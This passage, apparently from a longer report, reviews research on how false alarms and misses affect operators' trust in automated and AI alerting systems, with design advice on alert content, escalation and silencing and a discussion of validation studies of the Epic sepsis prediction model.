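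*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested the prediction about false alarms and misses with 32 students. Each student did a tracking task with a joystick while watching a gauge, and pressed a key if the gauge's value left a permitted range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and the permitted range changed every 30 seconds. After some practice, the students completed 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge went out of range in half of them.

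One group of students had no help, and the other three had a voice alert. One alert was perfect, one caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms, and one gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both faulty alerts were correct on 60% of trials. The students knew beforehand which kind of error to expect.

Misses had the predicted effect. Students with the miss-prone alert responded to true alerts in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect alert (0.41 seconds), so their compliance was intact. But they tracked less accurately because they were also watching the gauge, with an average tracking error of 182 on the experiment's scale, compared with 131 or less for the groups with a perfect alert or no alert.

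False alarms lowered compliance, also as predicted. Students with the false-alarm-prone alert took 1.69 seconds to respond when it was right, probably because they checked the gauge first. But their tracking was poor too, with an average error of 243, which Dixon and colleagues measured before any alert had sounded in the trial. These students didn't need to watch the gauge when the alert was silent, because it never missed a failure. They apparently watched it anyway, so false alarms had lowered reliance as well as compliance.

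Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. The extra alerts may have distracted the students. False alarms are also more noticeable than misses, and may convince people that the system is unreliable in general. Or the students may have been glancing at the gauge in advance to prepare for the next alert. That would make sense, since an alert sounded in 72 of that group's 80 trials and each one required a difficult reading. If they were trying to prepare, it didn't work, because this group was the slowest to respond.

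The experiment had only about eight students in each group, and few real alerting systems make just one kind of error. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the two responses are not independent, and that lowering a threshold to avoid misses may also make operators worse at their other work.

How obvious an error is may matter as much as its type. In 2006 Poornima Madhavan and colleagues had people search for targets with an automated aid that made mistakes on easy or difficult trials. People who saw the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and underestimated its reliability. Easy misses and easy false alarms had similar effects. Müller (2025) points out in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* that most of the experiments in which false alarms did more harm than misses used difficult tasks. People may not notice misses in such tasks,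 so false alarms could have done more harm partly because they were easier to see.

Systems that learn from data can make mistakes that no person would make, and these may lead operators to doubt later alerts that are correct. If CHARTwatch had paged a doctor because of the 700 °C body temperature in its historical records, the doctor might well have doubted its next page, even if that page was based on a subtle and correct reading of blood tests.

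### Evidence that points the other way

Müller ran three experiments in which people rated a simulated AI that highlighted anyone it detected near railway tracks. A miss there could mean a death, while a false alarm might only delay a train, so Müller had reason to doubt that people would judge false alarms more harshly. The position of the people in the images relative to the tracks affected the ratings most, even though the instructions had said the AI could not take this into account. Participants seem to have judged the danger of the situation as well as the AI's performance. They were auditing the system at leisure, and Müller notes that trust and performance can diverge, so the ratings don't show how a train driver would respond to repeated false alarms.

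Field data from air traffic control challenge the cry-wolf effect more directly. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined 495 alerts that warned US controllers of aircraft coming too close together. Nearly half were false. Controllers left more alerts unanswered at centres with more false alerts, but the study found no evidence that they were ignoring true alerts or responding to them later. Often they had redirected an aircraft before the alert came.

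Controllers watch the same aircraft on radar, so they can see whether an alert deserves a response. A nurse paged about a patient three rooms away has to walk over to check. The controllers' results therefore suggest that false alarms are least harmful where checking is quick. Those results are weaker evidence about an agent used because operators cannot watch everything themselves.

The newest driving experiments had mixed results. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, Song and Wolfe (2026) showed people short dashcam videos and asked them to spot hazards that required an immediate reaction. In the first experiment, with 46 drivers, every video contained a hazard. In one block, three beeps warned of the hazard in 80% of the videos, sometimes up to half a second early and sometimes a tenth of a second late. Drivers responded faster with all of these timings, by about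 400 milliseconds with the earliest, but their accuracy fell by about three percentage points. The drivers evidently tolerated both mistimed warnings and misses.

In the second experiment, 48 other drivers saw videos of which only half contained a hazard, so the beeps could now be false alarms. The beeps were right 80% of the time for one group and 50% for the other. Neither group spotted hazards faster or more accurately with the beeps than without them. This supports the finding that false alarms do particular harm, but it doesn't fit probability matching, which predicts that drivers with the better system would use it more.

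Song and Wolfe suggest that people may tolerate only a certain number of false alarms in a session, whatever the rate. Their drivers received at least 20, whereas drivers in several simulator studies that found warnings useful received eight or fewer. Other explanations are possible. The drivers were alert and already located 93% of hazards correctly, so warnings could not improve their performance much. In the first experiment they also knew that a hazard was coming, so they needed the beep only to know when.

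Research also distinguishes false alarms from unnecessary ones. If a car warns about a pedestrian who then stops at the kerb, the warning was unnecessary, but the driver can see what prompted it and is less likely to lose trust in the system than after a false alarm. Hospital alerts about patients who then recover may work the same way.

### The 70% figure

In a 2007 synthesis of about 20 experiments, Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid must be about 70% reliable to be worth having. Below that, people on average did worse with the aid than without it.

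The 70% figure is a useful warning that a poor aid can be worse than none, but it cannot serve as a standard for alerting agents. Reliability here means the share of all cases in which the aid is right. This measure is informative when events make up half the trials, as they did for Dixon and colleagues, but nearly meaningless when events are rare. CHARTwatch classifies 855 of every 1,000 admissions correctly, or 86%, which is well above 70%. However, a system that never alerted would classify 93% correctly. If the 70% figure were applied to PPV instead, CHARTwatch would fall far short at 26%, even though staff respond to it.

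Equally reliable alerts can also affect operators differently. The two faulty alerts in the gauge experiment were both right 60% of the time. Students whose alert was prone to false alarms detected failures less accurately than students with no alert, and took 1.91 seconds to respond instead of 0.82. Students whose alert was prone to misses did about as well on the gauge as those with no alert. Song and Wolfe's drivers got no benefit even from warnings that were right 80% of the time.

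The reliability of even a single system can be hard to measure. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, looked for a valid criterion of acceptable accuracy for its Conflict Probe, software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The FAA noted that the same software can appear very accurate or very inaccurate depending on the method of analysis.

How reliable an alerting system must be to improve operators' performance depends on how well they do the job without it, how busy they are and how easily they can check an alert. The surest way to find that threshold for a particular workplace is to compare operators' performance with and without the system.

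### Telling operators how often the system is wrong

If operators misjudge a system's reliability, the obvious remedy is to tell them how reliable it is. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* with 70 people who searched sonar images for naval mines. Half of the images contained a mine. A detection system marked suspicious objects and was right on 83% of images at both of its settings. Per 100 images, the low setting gave 6 false alarms and missed 11 mines, while the high setting gave 12 false alarms and missed 5. The researchers told only half of the participants which setting was in use and its false alarm rate.

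The informed group trusted the system more and was more consistent. Uninformed participants became more willing to report a mine when the system marked more objects, while informed participants kept about the same standard of evidence. But the informed group was no better at telling mines from other objects. Across both groups, people were right on 84% of images in their second session without the system and on 81% or 82% with it.

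The script gave people false alarm rates of 24% or 12% of trials, but these were the rates for mine-free images only. Across all trials, the true rates were half as high, at 12% or 6%. Trust may therefore have risen because people had been told openly that the system would make mistakes, rather than because they understood it more accurately.

An operator deciding whether to act on an alert needs to know the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct. The PPV was 79% at the high setting and 87% at the low one, but Knocton and colleagues didn't give people that number, and a false alarm rate is easy to mistake for it. The confusion would be worse on a hospital ward, where a false alarm rate of 12% can go with a PPV of 26%.

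Feedback on each decision is another way to inform people. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, had 80 students sort faulty products from sound ones with the help of an automated cue. The cue was right 90% of the time for half of the students and 70% of the time for the others. The researchers chose images that an unaided person would classify correctly about 80% of the time, so that people's own accuracy would fall between that of the two systems.

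Students with the better system used it too little. They trusted their own judgement as much as the system, although the system was clearly better. Feedback increased their trust in the system, their use of it and their accuracy. Students with the poorer system used it too much, and still did so after feedback. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat such a system as a team member whose view should be considered, without asking whether they or the system are better at the task.

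### Trusting a system too much

Too much trust can take the form of automation bias, which is following wrong advice from automation, or complacency, which is failing to notice a problem when the automation gives no advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, studied both in cases where automation failed for the first time after working correctly for a while. With an alerting agent, automation bias means treating a false alarm as real, and complacency means missing an event because the agent was silent.

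In the gauge experiment, students using the false-alarm-prone system wrongly reported a failure on 35% of trials with a false alarm, compared with 8% of trials when the system was correctly silent. They did this even though they had known from the start that it gave false alarms, and it had given dozens. So people can comply too slowly with true alerts and too readily with false ones in the same session.

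Complacency is harder to establish. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) write of operators' "apparent" over-reliance. The qualification is worth keeping because an operator who misses an event while the system is silent may have been checking as often as the risk justified and been unlucky. Showing complacency requires evidence that the operator checked less often than was sensible.

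In the Toronto data, the average patient without an alert still had a 3.6% risk of dying or going to the ICU. If missing a deterioration is 50 times as bad as making an unnecessary check, checks are worthwhile above a risk of about 2%. By this standard, a nurse who skipped checking the average patient without an alert would be complacent, even though about 96% of these patients neither died nor went to the ICU. If missing a deterioration is only 20 times as bad, the cutoff is nearly 5% and skipping the check would be reasonable.

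Operators are more likely to become complacent when an alerting system performs well. An operator who has seen the system correctly raise no alert hundreds of times has had no practice at finding the events it misses. Operators therefore still need to check for missed events when the detector improves, even though checking feels more pointless.

John Lee and Katrina See, in their review *Trust in Automation* (2004), argue that designers should aim for calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do. People neglect a useful system if they trust it too little, and use it where it fails if they trust it too much. Trust should also vary with the system's performance. If a system works well on older patients and poorly on younger ones, someone who trusts it equally for both is badly calibrated, even if that level of trust is right on average.

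Calibrated trust in an alerting agent must also differ between alerts and silences. A nurse in Toronto should trust a silence far more than an alert. A questionnaire that measures only overall trust in the system combines these two beliefs. A middling score could come from a nurse who trusts each about the right amount, or from one who doubts the silences and believes every alert.

### Alarms that people turned off

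The alarm stayed on in the experiments, but people at work can sometimes turn it off. In April 2016 the fishing vessel *Louisa* flooded and sank off the coast of Scotland, and three of its crew drowned. The crew had deactivated the flood alarm because it had so often woken them for no reason, according to the UK accident investigators' report cited in *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors* (Houghton, Martinetti and Majumdar, 2024).

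False alarms can lead an organization, rather than the operators who receive them, to turn off an alert system. In August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 hit a hill while approaching the airport in Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The controllers had a system that could alert them when an aircraft was dangerously low. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, the FAA had inhibited the system over most of the surrounding area because of nuisance alerts. Without that change, it would have alerted the controller about a minute before the impact. The Board attributed the crash mainly to the captain's handling of the approach and the other crew members' failure to monitor it, and named the inhibited system as a contributing factor.

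Turning off an alarm, like setting its threshold too high for anything to reach, stops both false alarms and all detection. A high but reachable threshold would have kept at least the alerts about the most obvious danger. On the *Louisa*, the crew members whose sleep was interrupted by the alarm were also the ones at risk of drowning. At Guam, a decision made to spare controllers from false alarms put passengers at risk, and they had no way of knowing about it.

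### The operator and the alarm as one detector

In 1985 Robert Sorkin and David Woods proposed analysing an alarm and the person monitoring it as a single two-stage system, in which the alarm flags cases and the person judges which are real. They showed that the best threshold for the alarm alone is generally not the best for the pair, because a large number of alerts changes how the person spends time and judges evidence.

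Dixon and colleagues report agreement rates, so each faulty alert's performance can be compared with that of the students using it.

| | False-alarm-prone alert | Miss-prone alert |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that triggered an alert | 100% | 20% |
| Failures that students reported | 93% | 96% |
| Failure-free trials with an alert | 80% | 0% |
| Failure-free trials that students reported as failures | 30% | 18% |

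The alert that caught every failure led to slightly fewer detections than the alert that missed four out of five. Students with the miss-prone alert found nearly all of the failures it missed because they had only one gauge to watch and it failed in half of the trials, but their tracking was worse. A nurse with a ward full of patients couldn't make up for a detector that missed 80% of events. Still, testing the alerts alone would have ranked the two systems in the wrong order for this task.

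Wiczorek and Meyer note that experiments have often found a person working with an alarm to be less accurate than the alarm by itself, although two detectors should in principle do better together than either alone. In the mine search, people were right on 84% of images alone and the system was right on 83%, but participants using the system reached only 81% or 82%. If their errors were independent and their evidence followed the bell curves assumed earlier, someone who combined the two perfectly would be right about 90% of the time. Independence is too generous an assumption, because a faint mine is hard for both a person and software to detect, but even so people seem to have gained nothing from a system about as accurate as they were.

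The simplest way to estimate the share of events that an alarm and its operators catch together is to multiply the alarm's sensitivity by the share of true alerts that operators act on. In an invented example, one detector detects 95% of events but gives so many false alarms that operators respond to only half of its alerts. A second detects 80%, and operators respond to 90% of its alerts. If operators respond to true and false alerts equally often, and nobody discovers the remaining events in another way, the first detector and its operators catch 47.5% of events (0.95 × 0.50), and the second detector and its operators catch 72% (0.80 × 0.90). Operators would have to respond to about 76% of the first detector's alerts to catch as many events as with the second.

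## What should an alert say, and who should receive it?

Developers can get operators to respond to more true alerts without changing the model, by making each alert easier to act on and making sure it reaches someone who will respond.

### What a usable alert contains

The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011), a briefing note for industrial plants, lists what people need in order to respond to an alarm. They have to notice it, understand quickly what caused it and how serious it is, know what to do first, have time to do it, and know when the situation is back to normal. A page that reads "High risk: bed 14" gives a nurse very little of this. Here is an invented rewrite:

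> Bed 14, Mr Adams, 71. Breathing worse since 22:00.
> Breathing rate 26 (was 18), oxygen 91% (was 96%), measured at 02:50. Last blood test 19 hours ago.
> About 30 in 100 patients with this score die or need intensive care.
> See him by 03:30. First, repeat his vital signs and check that his oxygen is connected.
> Sent at 03:00 to Nurse Patel. Goes to the charge nurse at 03:10 if not accepted.

The message gives the time of the readings as well as the time of the alert, because in a system like CHARTwatch the two can be hours apart. A nurse who saw Mr Adams at 02:30 needs to know whether the alert is based on readings taken since then.

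The likelihood given in the alert is the figure for patients with the same score, not the system's overall positive predictive value. A frequency such as "30 in 100" is harder to misread than "high", which could refer to probability, severity or urgency.

An alert should state urgency on its own line, separately from likelihood. Chemical Engineering Progress' *Plug Holes in Swiss Cheese Model* (2017) recommends setting an alarm's priority by the severity of the consequences and the time available to respond. A gas leak that is only 5% likely may need someone within two minutes, while a patient who will almost certainly need a conversation about palliative care can often wait until morning.

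The raw readings let the nurse check the alert. Gérard and Manzey found in 2010 that this kind of access can reduce the cry-wolf effect, because people can cross-check a doubtful alarm instead of ignoring it. But cross-checking takes time from other work, so showing a few relevant readings with a link to the rest is probably better than showing the whole chart.

Finally, an alert should state the first action to take. According to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, every alarm should have a defined response, and operators should have enough time to carry it out before conditions get worse. The Toronto page links to a protocol, but putting the first step in the message saves a busy nurse from opening it. If the designers can't name a first step, they should ask whether the message needs to interrupt anyone.

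### Graded alerts

A likelihood alarm display indicates how probable an event is, usually in two or three grades, whereas an ordinary alarm is only on or off. In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested likelihood displays on people who were doing a tracking task while judging whether four numbers on a display came from a "signal". A simulated monitoring system indicated how likely a signal was. They concluded that automated monitoring can improve performance on both tasks, that likelihood displays can help people divide their attention, and that the extra information doesn't necessarily add to their workload.

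Whether grading helps depends on how people responded to alerts before they were graded. Suppose the roughly 155 alerts per 1,000 admissions in Toronto were split into 50 red alerts, 25 of them true, and 105 amber alerts, 15 of them true. Staff who match their response rate to the share of alerts that are true, as most students did in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues, would respond to 26% of ungraded alerts and reach about 10 of the 40 true ones. With grades, they would respond to half of the red alerts and 14% of the amber ones, reaching about 15 true alerts with the same total of 40 responses.

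The real Toronto staff already responded to 74% of alerts. If they responded equally often to true and false alerts, they responded to about 30 of the 40 true ones. If grading led them to answer every red alert but only 14% of the amber ones, they would respond to 27 true alerts. They would avoid about 47 unnecessary checks but miss two or three more deteriorating patients. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the harm from the extra misses outweighs the benefit of fewer checks.

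Researchers have raised the same worry about cockpits, where pilots might respond less to a warning labelled as unlikely. The obvious precaution is to attach a different action to each grade. A red alert might call for a doctor at the bedside, and an amber one for a new set of vital signs within the hour. An amber alert with no action attached is easy to ignore, even though a 14% chance is far above the 2% at which checking is worthwhile.

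### Confidence figures

A percentage is a finer grade, but the operator still has to work out what to do with it. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, examine this problem in security operations centres (SOCs), where analysts escalate or close each alert. They compare three displays, using two standard classifiers on a public set of network records. In scoring errors, they weight a missed attack ten times as heavily as a false escalation.

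| Classifier | Simulated display | Escalates at | Missed attacks | False escalations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Label only | 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Raw confidence | 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Calibrated confidence with advice | 9.1% | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Label only | 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
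| Random forest | Raw confidence | 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Calibrated confidence with advice | 9.1% | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The improvement in the third and sixth rows is large, but no analyst took part. Each "display" is a fixed rule for when an imagined analyst escalates an alert, and the rules use different thresholds. The 9.1% threshold is the cost rule again, 1/(1 + 10), so one would expect a lower cost. Chowdhury and Tanvir also add a safety rule that escalates highly uncertain alerts, but it cannot change any decision here because it covers probabilities from 45% to 55%, all well above the 9.1% threshold. They write that raw confidence made both classifiers perform worse, but its cost with the random forest was slightly lower than with labels alone.

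The simulation shows how much a threshold matters once the probabilities are calibrated. It doesn't measure how a confidence figure affects a person's accuracy, which Chowdhury and Tanvir leave to a future test with 40 students and security staff.

Their proposal to show advice next to the number still seems sensible to me on design grounds, since a reader could easily take "20% likely" as a reason to close an alert that should be escalated under the cost rule.

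 The same display could read "20% likely; escalate anything above 9%".

### Evidence and explanations

There is better evidence, from a study with people, on showing operators the situation itself. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023) describes an experiment in which volunteers decided whether to land a probe on Mars, with 90 people in each of two phases. Some first saw the satellite positions, weather and entry angle, others saw these and answered questions about them, and the rest saw none of this information. Everyone then studied charts of the proposed landing, made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and could change their decision.

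In the first phase the AI was always right. Before people saw its recommendation, their own choices matched it 60% to 85% of the time if they lacked the background information, and 80% to 95% of the time if they had it. After seeing the recommendation, all groups agreed with it about 90% of the time, so final agreement alone would have hidden the difference in how well people understood the situation.

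In the second phase, the AI was right only 60% of the time. People with the background information were significantly less likely to follow it when it was wrong, though they still followed it in about 40% of those cases. They also reported more effort and mental demand. Their ratings of the AI's capabilities did not differ significantly from the other groups' ratings, which is another reason not to judge a display by a trust questionnaire.

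This was a favourable test because the AI failed in particular weather conditions, the weather was part of what people saw, and nobody was under time pressure. Raw readings would help a nurse less if they didn't show the cause of the error, such as a mislabelled blood sample.

An explanation, unlike raw evidence, describes how the model reached its score, for instance by listing the readings that raised it most. Srivastava and colleagues point out that small changes in the input can produce very different explanations with LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods. Chowdhury and Tanvir cite earlier research in which people placed too much trust in a model that seemed easy to interpret, even when its predictions were unreliable.

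An explanation that makes true and false alerts equally convincing leads operators to accept more alerts without making better decisions. Suppose an explanation raises the share of alerts an operator accepts from 60% to 80%, whether or not the alert is true. If half of the alerts are true, the operator makes the right decision on 50% of them either way. If only 26% are true, as in Toronto, the share of right decisions falls from about 45% to 36%. The extra responses might still be worth having if missed events do serious harm, but a rule to check every alert would achieve that more simply. An explanation is useful only if it widens the gap between how often operators accept true alerts and how often they accept false ones, so a test of explanations has to include false alerts.

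### How many alarms can one person handle?

Chemical plants and refineries have long dealt with operators getting too many alarms. The main references are the American standard ISA-18.2, its international counterpart IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, a guide from a British association of equipment users. The current edition of the guide is *Alarm Systems* (2024).

In alarm management, an alarm indicates a problem that requires the operator to act. EEMUA treats lesser notices, including what it calls "alerts", as separate functions. Before an alarm goes into service, a team reviews it in a process called rationalisation, recording its cause, its consequence, the corrective action and the time available to respond. A message that requires no action from the operator fails this review, even if it is accurate.

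The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) sets a target of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes in normal running, because it takes about that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the plant recover. During an upset, the target is no more than ten alarms in any ten minutes. Above that rate the operator is in an alarm flood, which ends only when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The target split by priority is about 80% low, 15% medium and 5% high.

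The Energy Institute compares EEMUA's recommendations with figures from industry, which it credits to the software company Matrikon.

| Measure | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
| Alarms permanently on | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 |
| Share with high priority | 5% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

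When more than a third of alarms are labelled high priority, the label no longer helps an operator choose between them. Reising and Montgomery (2005), in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, studied 37 operator consoles and found that the target alarm rate for normal operation was achievable, though some consoles did not meet it.

A few alarms often cause most of the activity operators have to deal with. At one petrochemical plant that the Energy Institute describes, nine alarms produced 85% of the activity, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%, which cut the average rate by 26%. The plant had started at about one alarm a minute, so operators still received more than seven every ten minutes.

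These limits apply to a person's total load, so an AI agent's alerts count toward them along with those from every other system the person has to respond to. CHARTwatch sends fewer than two alerts a day on average, but the nurse who gets them also hears bedside monitors, call bells and the phone. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that its numbers suit large plants with central control rooms and that other workplaces need to set their own.

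The standards also limit how much safety anyone may claim for an alarm. HSE's *Control systems* says that in a well-designed system, engineers typically assume that the operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, one in 100 may be possible. At the one-in-ten rate, even a perfect detector can reduce the risk by a factor of only ten. If the detector catches 95% of events, the operator responds correctly to 85.5% of all events, and the risk falls by a factor of about seven. For alarms that a company counts on to prevent a major accident, HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats the operator's response as part of the safety function and calls for extra documentation, training and testing.

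### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, and lightning started a fire at one of them. Staff shut down most of the connected plant but kept running the catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products.

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* describes what followed. A valve at the outlet of one vessel was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept pushing flammable liquid into the vessel until it was full. The liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which could not handle it, and a pipe failed. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped, reached a source of ignition some 110 metres away and exploded. The fires burned until the Tuesday evening.

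This took about five hours, and the operators faced what HSE calls a barrage of alarms throughout. HSE concludes that the excessive number of alarms made their response less effective, and that the control panel graphics did not give them the overview of the process they needed. It also blames poor maintenance, an unassessed change to the plant and the attempts to keep the unit running.

An alarm flood differs from the cry-wolf effect because many of the alarms during a real upset may be true, and a detector with a higher PPV would not reduce their number. The operators had no way to pick out the most important fact, that liquid was entering a vessel and not leaving it. An alerting agent that compared the two flows could have reported this in one message, with a warning that the valve's indicator might be wrong. An alerting agent could also make a flood worse. If a fault in a hospital laboratory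 shifted every blood result, a model that scored each patient separately might send dozens of pages about the same fault.

Operators tend to stop using alarms when too many arrive at once. According to the Energy Institute, operators who face as few as ten alarms a minute will quickly abandon the alarm list and look for another way to solve the problem. At the Longford gas plant in Australia, where explosions killed two people in 1998, operators routinely ignored alarms that came at a rate of 300 to 400 a day. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that investigators counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift in one earlier incident.

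### From the alert to a person who acts

CHARTwatch's pages go to two phones, and each recipient may assume that the other has gone to see the patient. It is safer for the system to assign each alert to one named person from the current shift list and to mark any other copies as information only.

The owner then has to acknowledge the alert. In many control rooms, acknowledging an alarm mainly stops the noise. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* (Stanton et al.) cites research from 1984 in which operators tended to acknowledge repeating alarms before finding out where they came from. On some panels, the light stays on steadily after an alarm is acknowledged, so it is hard to tell which alarm came last. An acknowledgement should therefore mean "I am dealing with this", and the owner needs a second button for "I can't", which passes the alert on at once. The case should stay open until the owner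 records what they found.

If the owner does not respond within a time limit, the alert should go to someone else. Designers can set that limit by working backwards from when harm is likely. Suppose a patient is likely to need treatment within 60 minutes, and an examination and the first treatment take 30. That leaves 30 minutes to find someone. The first person might get ten minutes and the second another ten, with ten in reserve. Giving the first person a fixed limit of 30 minutes would leave no time to find anyone else.

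If the first person doesn't accept the alert within the time limit, the system sends it to a second person, with a note of who has already received it and when. Their failures to accept alerts often won't be independent, since a nurse and a doctor from the same ward may both be at the same cardiac arrest. The second or third recipient should therefore work somewhere else, as Kaiser's remote nurses do. If two people each fail to accept one alert in ten, and their failures are independent, both fail only one time in 100. The last recipient in the chain should be one that is always staffed, such as the hospital switchboard.

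When an alert turns out to be wrong, the cancellation has to reach everyone who received the original, including people who heard about it by phone, and anyone already on the way should have to confirm that they have seen it. At Kenwood High School in Maryland, police responded to an AI alert that reviewers had already cancelled. The cancellation should distinguish a false alarm, which means people can stand down, from an event someone is already handling, which may still leave them with work to do. Whoever cancels should give their name and a reason, because cancelling a correct alert by mistake means a real event is missed.

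### Passive displays, grouping and silencing

A message that can wait until the operator next looks at a screen doesn't need to interrupt anyone. CHARTwatch's email to charge nurses works this way. A passive display takes attention only when someone looks at it, but it won't alert anyone to a patient who deteriorates three hours before the next check.

In control rooms, a new alarm often flashes and sounds, and after the operator acknowledges it, the light stays on until the fault clears. A hospital ward could do the same by turning each acknowledged page into a mark on the team's list that disappears when the patient's risk falls. This also lets staff see when things are back to normal. These displays have to stay short, however. The IChemE Safety Centre gives a target of fewer than five or ten stale alarms, depending on the standard. Stale alarms are those that have stayed on for a long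 period, such as 24 hours.

Grouping combines related alerts into one message. If an attacker tries 40 computers from one stolen account, an analyst needs one alert that lists all 40. But grouping can hide a separate event. If a second attacker reaches one of those computers an hour later, the system may add that alert to a group the analyst has already accepted. A group should therefore show its most serious alert and its latest one, and the system should interrupt the analyst again when a new alert is more serious or appears to have another cause.

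Repeated alerts often come from a reading that hovers around the alarm limit. If an oxygen alarm sounds below 90% and a patient's level moves between 89% and 91%, the alarm will keep starting and stopping, which engineers call chattering. One remedy is a deadband, which here would keep the alarm from resetting until the level reached 93%. Another is a short delay before the alarm sounds, though this also delays the warning when the fall is real.

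Silencing goes further. After the Toronto system pages staff about a patient, it sends no more pages about that patient for 48 hours. If it pages staff on Monday morning about an infection and the patient starts bleeding on Tuesday evening, it won't send a second page until Wednesday. By then the ward has changed shifts several times, and the people on duty may never have seen the first page. Researchers have measured the effect of silencing on sepsis alerts, but the best silencing period for sepsis may not suit a bleed.

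In process plants, an operator can "shelve" a nuisance alarm, and the system brings it back after a time limit. An alerting agent could treat silenced cases the same way. A visible list would show when each silence ends, and staff would review it at every handover. The agent should also end a silence early if the patient's risk rises well above what it was when staff were first paged, or if new readings suggest a different problem.

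## Do AI alerts improve hospital care?

Researchers test hospital alerts in two ways. Validation studies measure how well a system detects trouble by comparing its alerts with what later happened to the patients. Outcome studies compare patients whose staff had the system with those whose staff did not. Both kinds of study are common for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early antibiotics reduce deaths from sepsis, so a few hours' warning ought to help.

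### Two versions of the Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. An early validation in admitted patients found that the model missed two thirds of septic patients (33% sensitivity) and gave about seven false alerts for each true one (12% positive predictive value). One likely reason is that it used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who has prescribed antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert that depends on the prescription comes too late to be useful.

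The model did no better in emergency departments. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county hospitals in Houston. It reported a sensitivity of 14.7% and a PPV of 7.6% for sepsis within six hours of an alert. Of the 2,253 septic patients who had an alert at some point, half had it only after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero. The alert was a pop-up that appeared when a clinician opened the patient's chart, which may account for some of the delay. The paper's main calculation counts 550 patients who became septic within six hours of an alert, but its timing analysis counts 1,126. The larger number would raise the PPV to about 16%.

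Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters in four US health systems, all of which had retrained it. To compare the sites fairly, the study set each one's threshold at the score that caught 60% of septic patients. The last column below is an estimate from the other figures.

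| Health system | Threshold score | Patients with sepsis | Area under ROC curve | Specificity | PPV | Patients flagged per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 4.1% | 0.82 | 83% | 13% | about 190 |
| Oregon | 29 | 6.4% | 0.85 | 88% | 26% | about 150 |
| Emory (Georgia) | 37 | 3.5% | 0.90 | 94% | 25% | about 80 |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 35 | 1.8% | 0.92 | 96% | 20% | about 50 |

Catching the same share of septic patients required an alert threshold of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught well under 60% of its septic patients. Michigan also had to flag nearly four times as many patients per 1,000 as MetroHealth. The model did better at Emory and MetroHealth, where most sepsis began in the emergency department. Sepsis that begins later in a hospital stay is harder to predict because those patients tend to have more complicated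 illnesses.

Version 2 is better than version 1, which had a PPV of only 7% to 14% on the same patients at the same sensitivity. Version 2's alerts also came a median of 1.4 hours (Emory) to 7.1 hours (Michigan) before a clinician first ordered antibiotics, a blood lactate test or a culture.

The 60% sensitivity was calculated without some patients, however. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a full blood count isn't available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who became septic during that hour without one. These were 30% of septic patients in Michigan and 10% at Emory. If they are included, the model gave advance warning of only about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases. Staff had probably already noticed many of the excluded patients, since they were ill on arrival.

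An alert can also raise its own measured accuracy. The study counted a patient as septic only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt those orders. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after version 2 went live, which suggests the effect was small. But all four sites had already been using version 1 alerts, so their earlier rates may have included the same effect.

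### Counting patients or counting predictions

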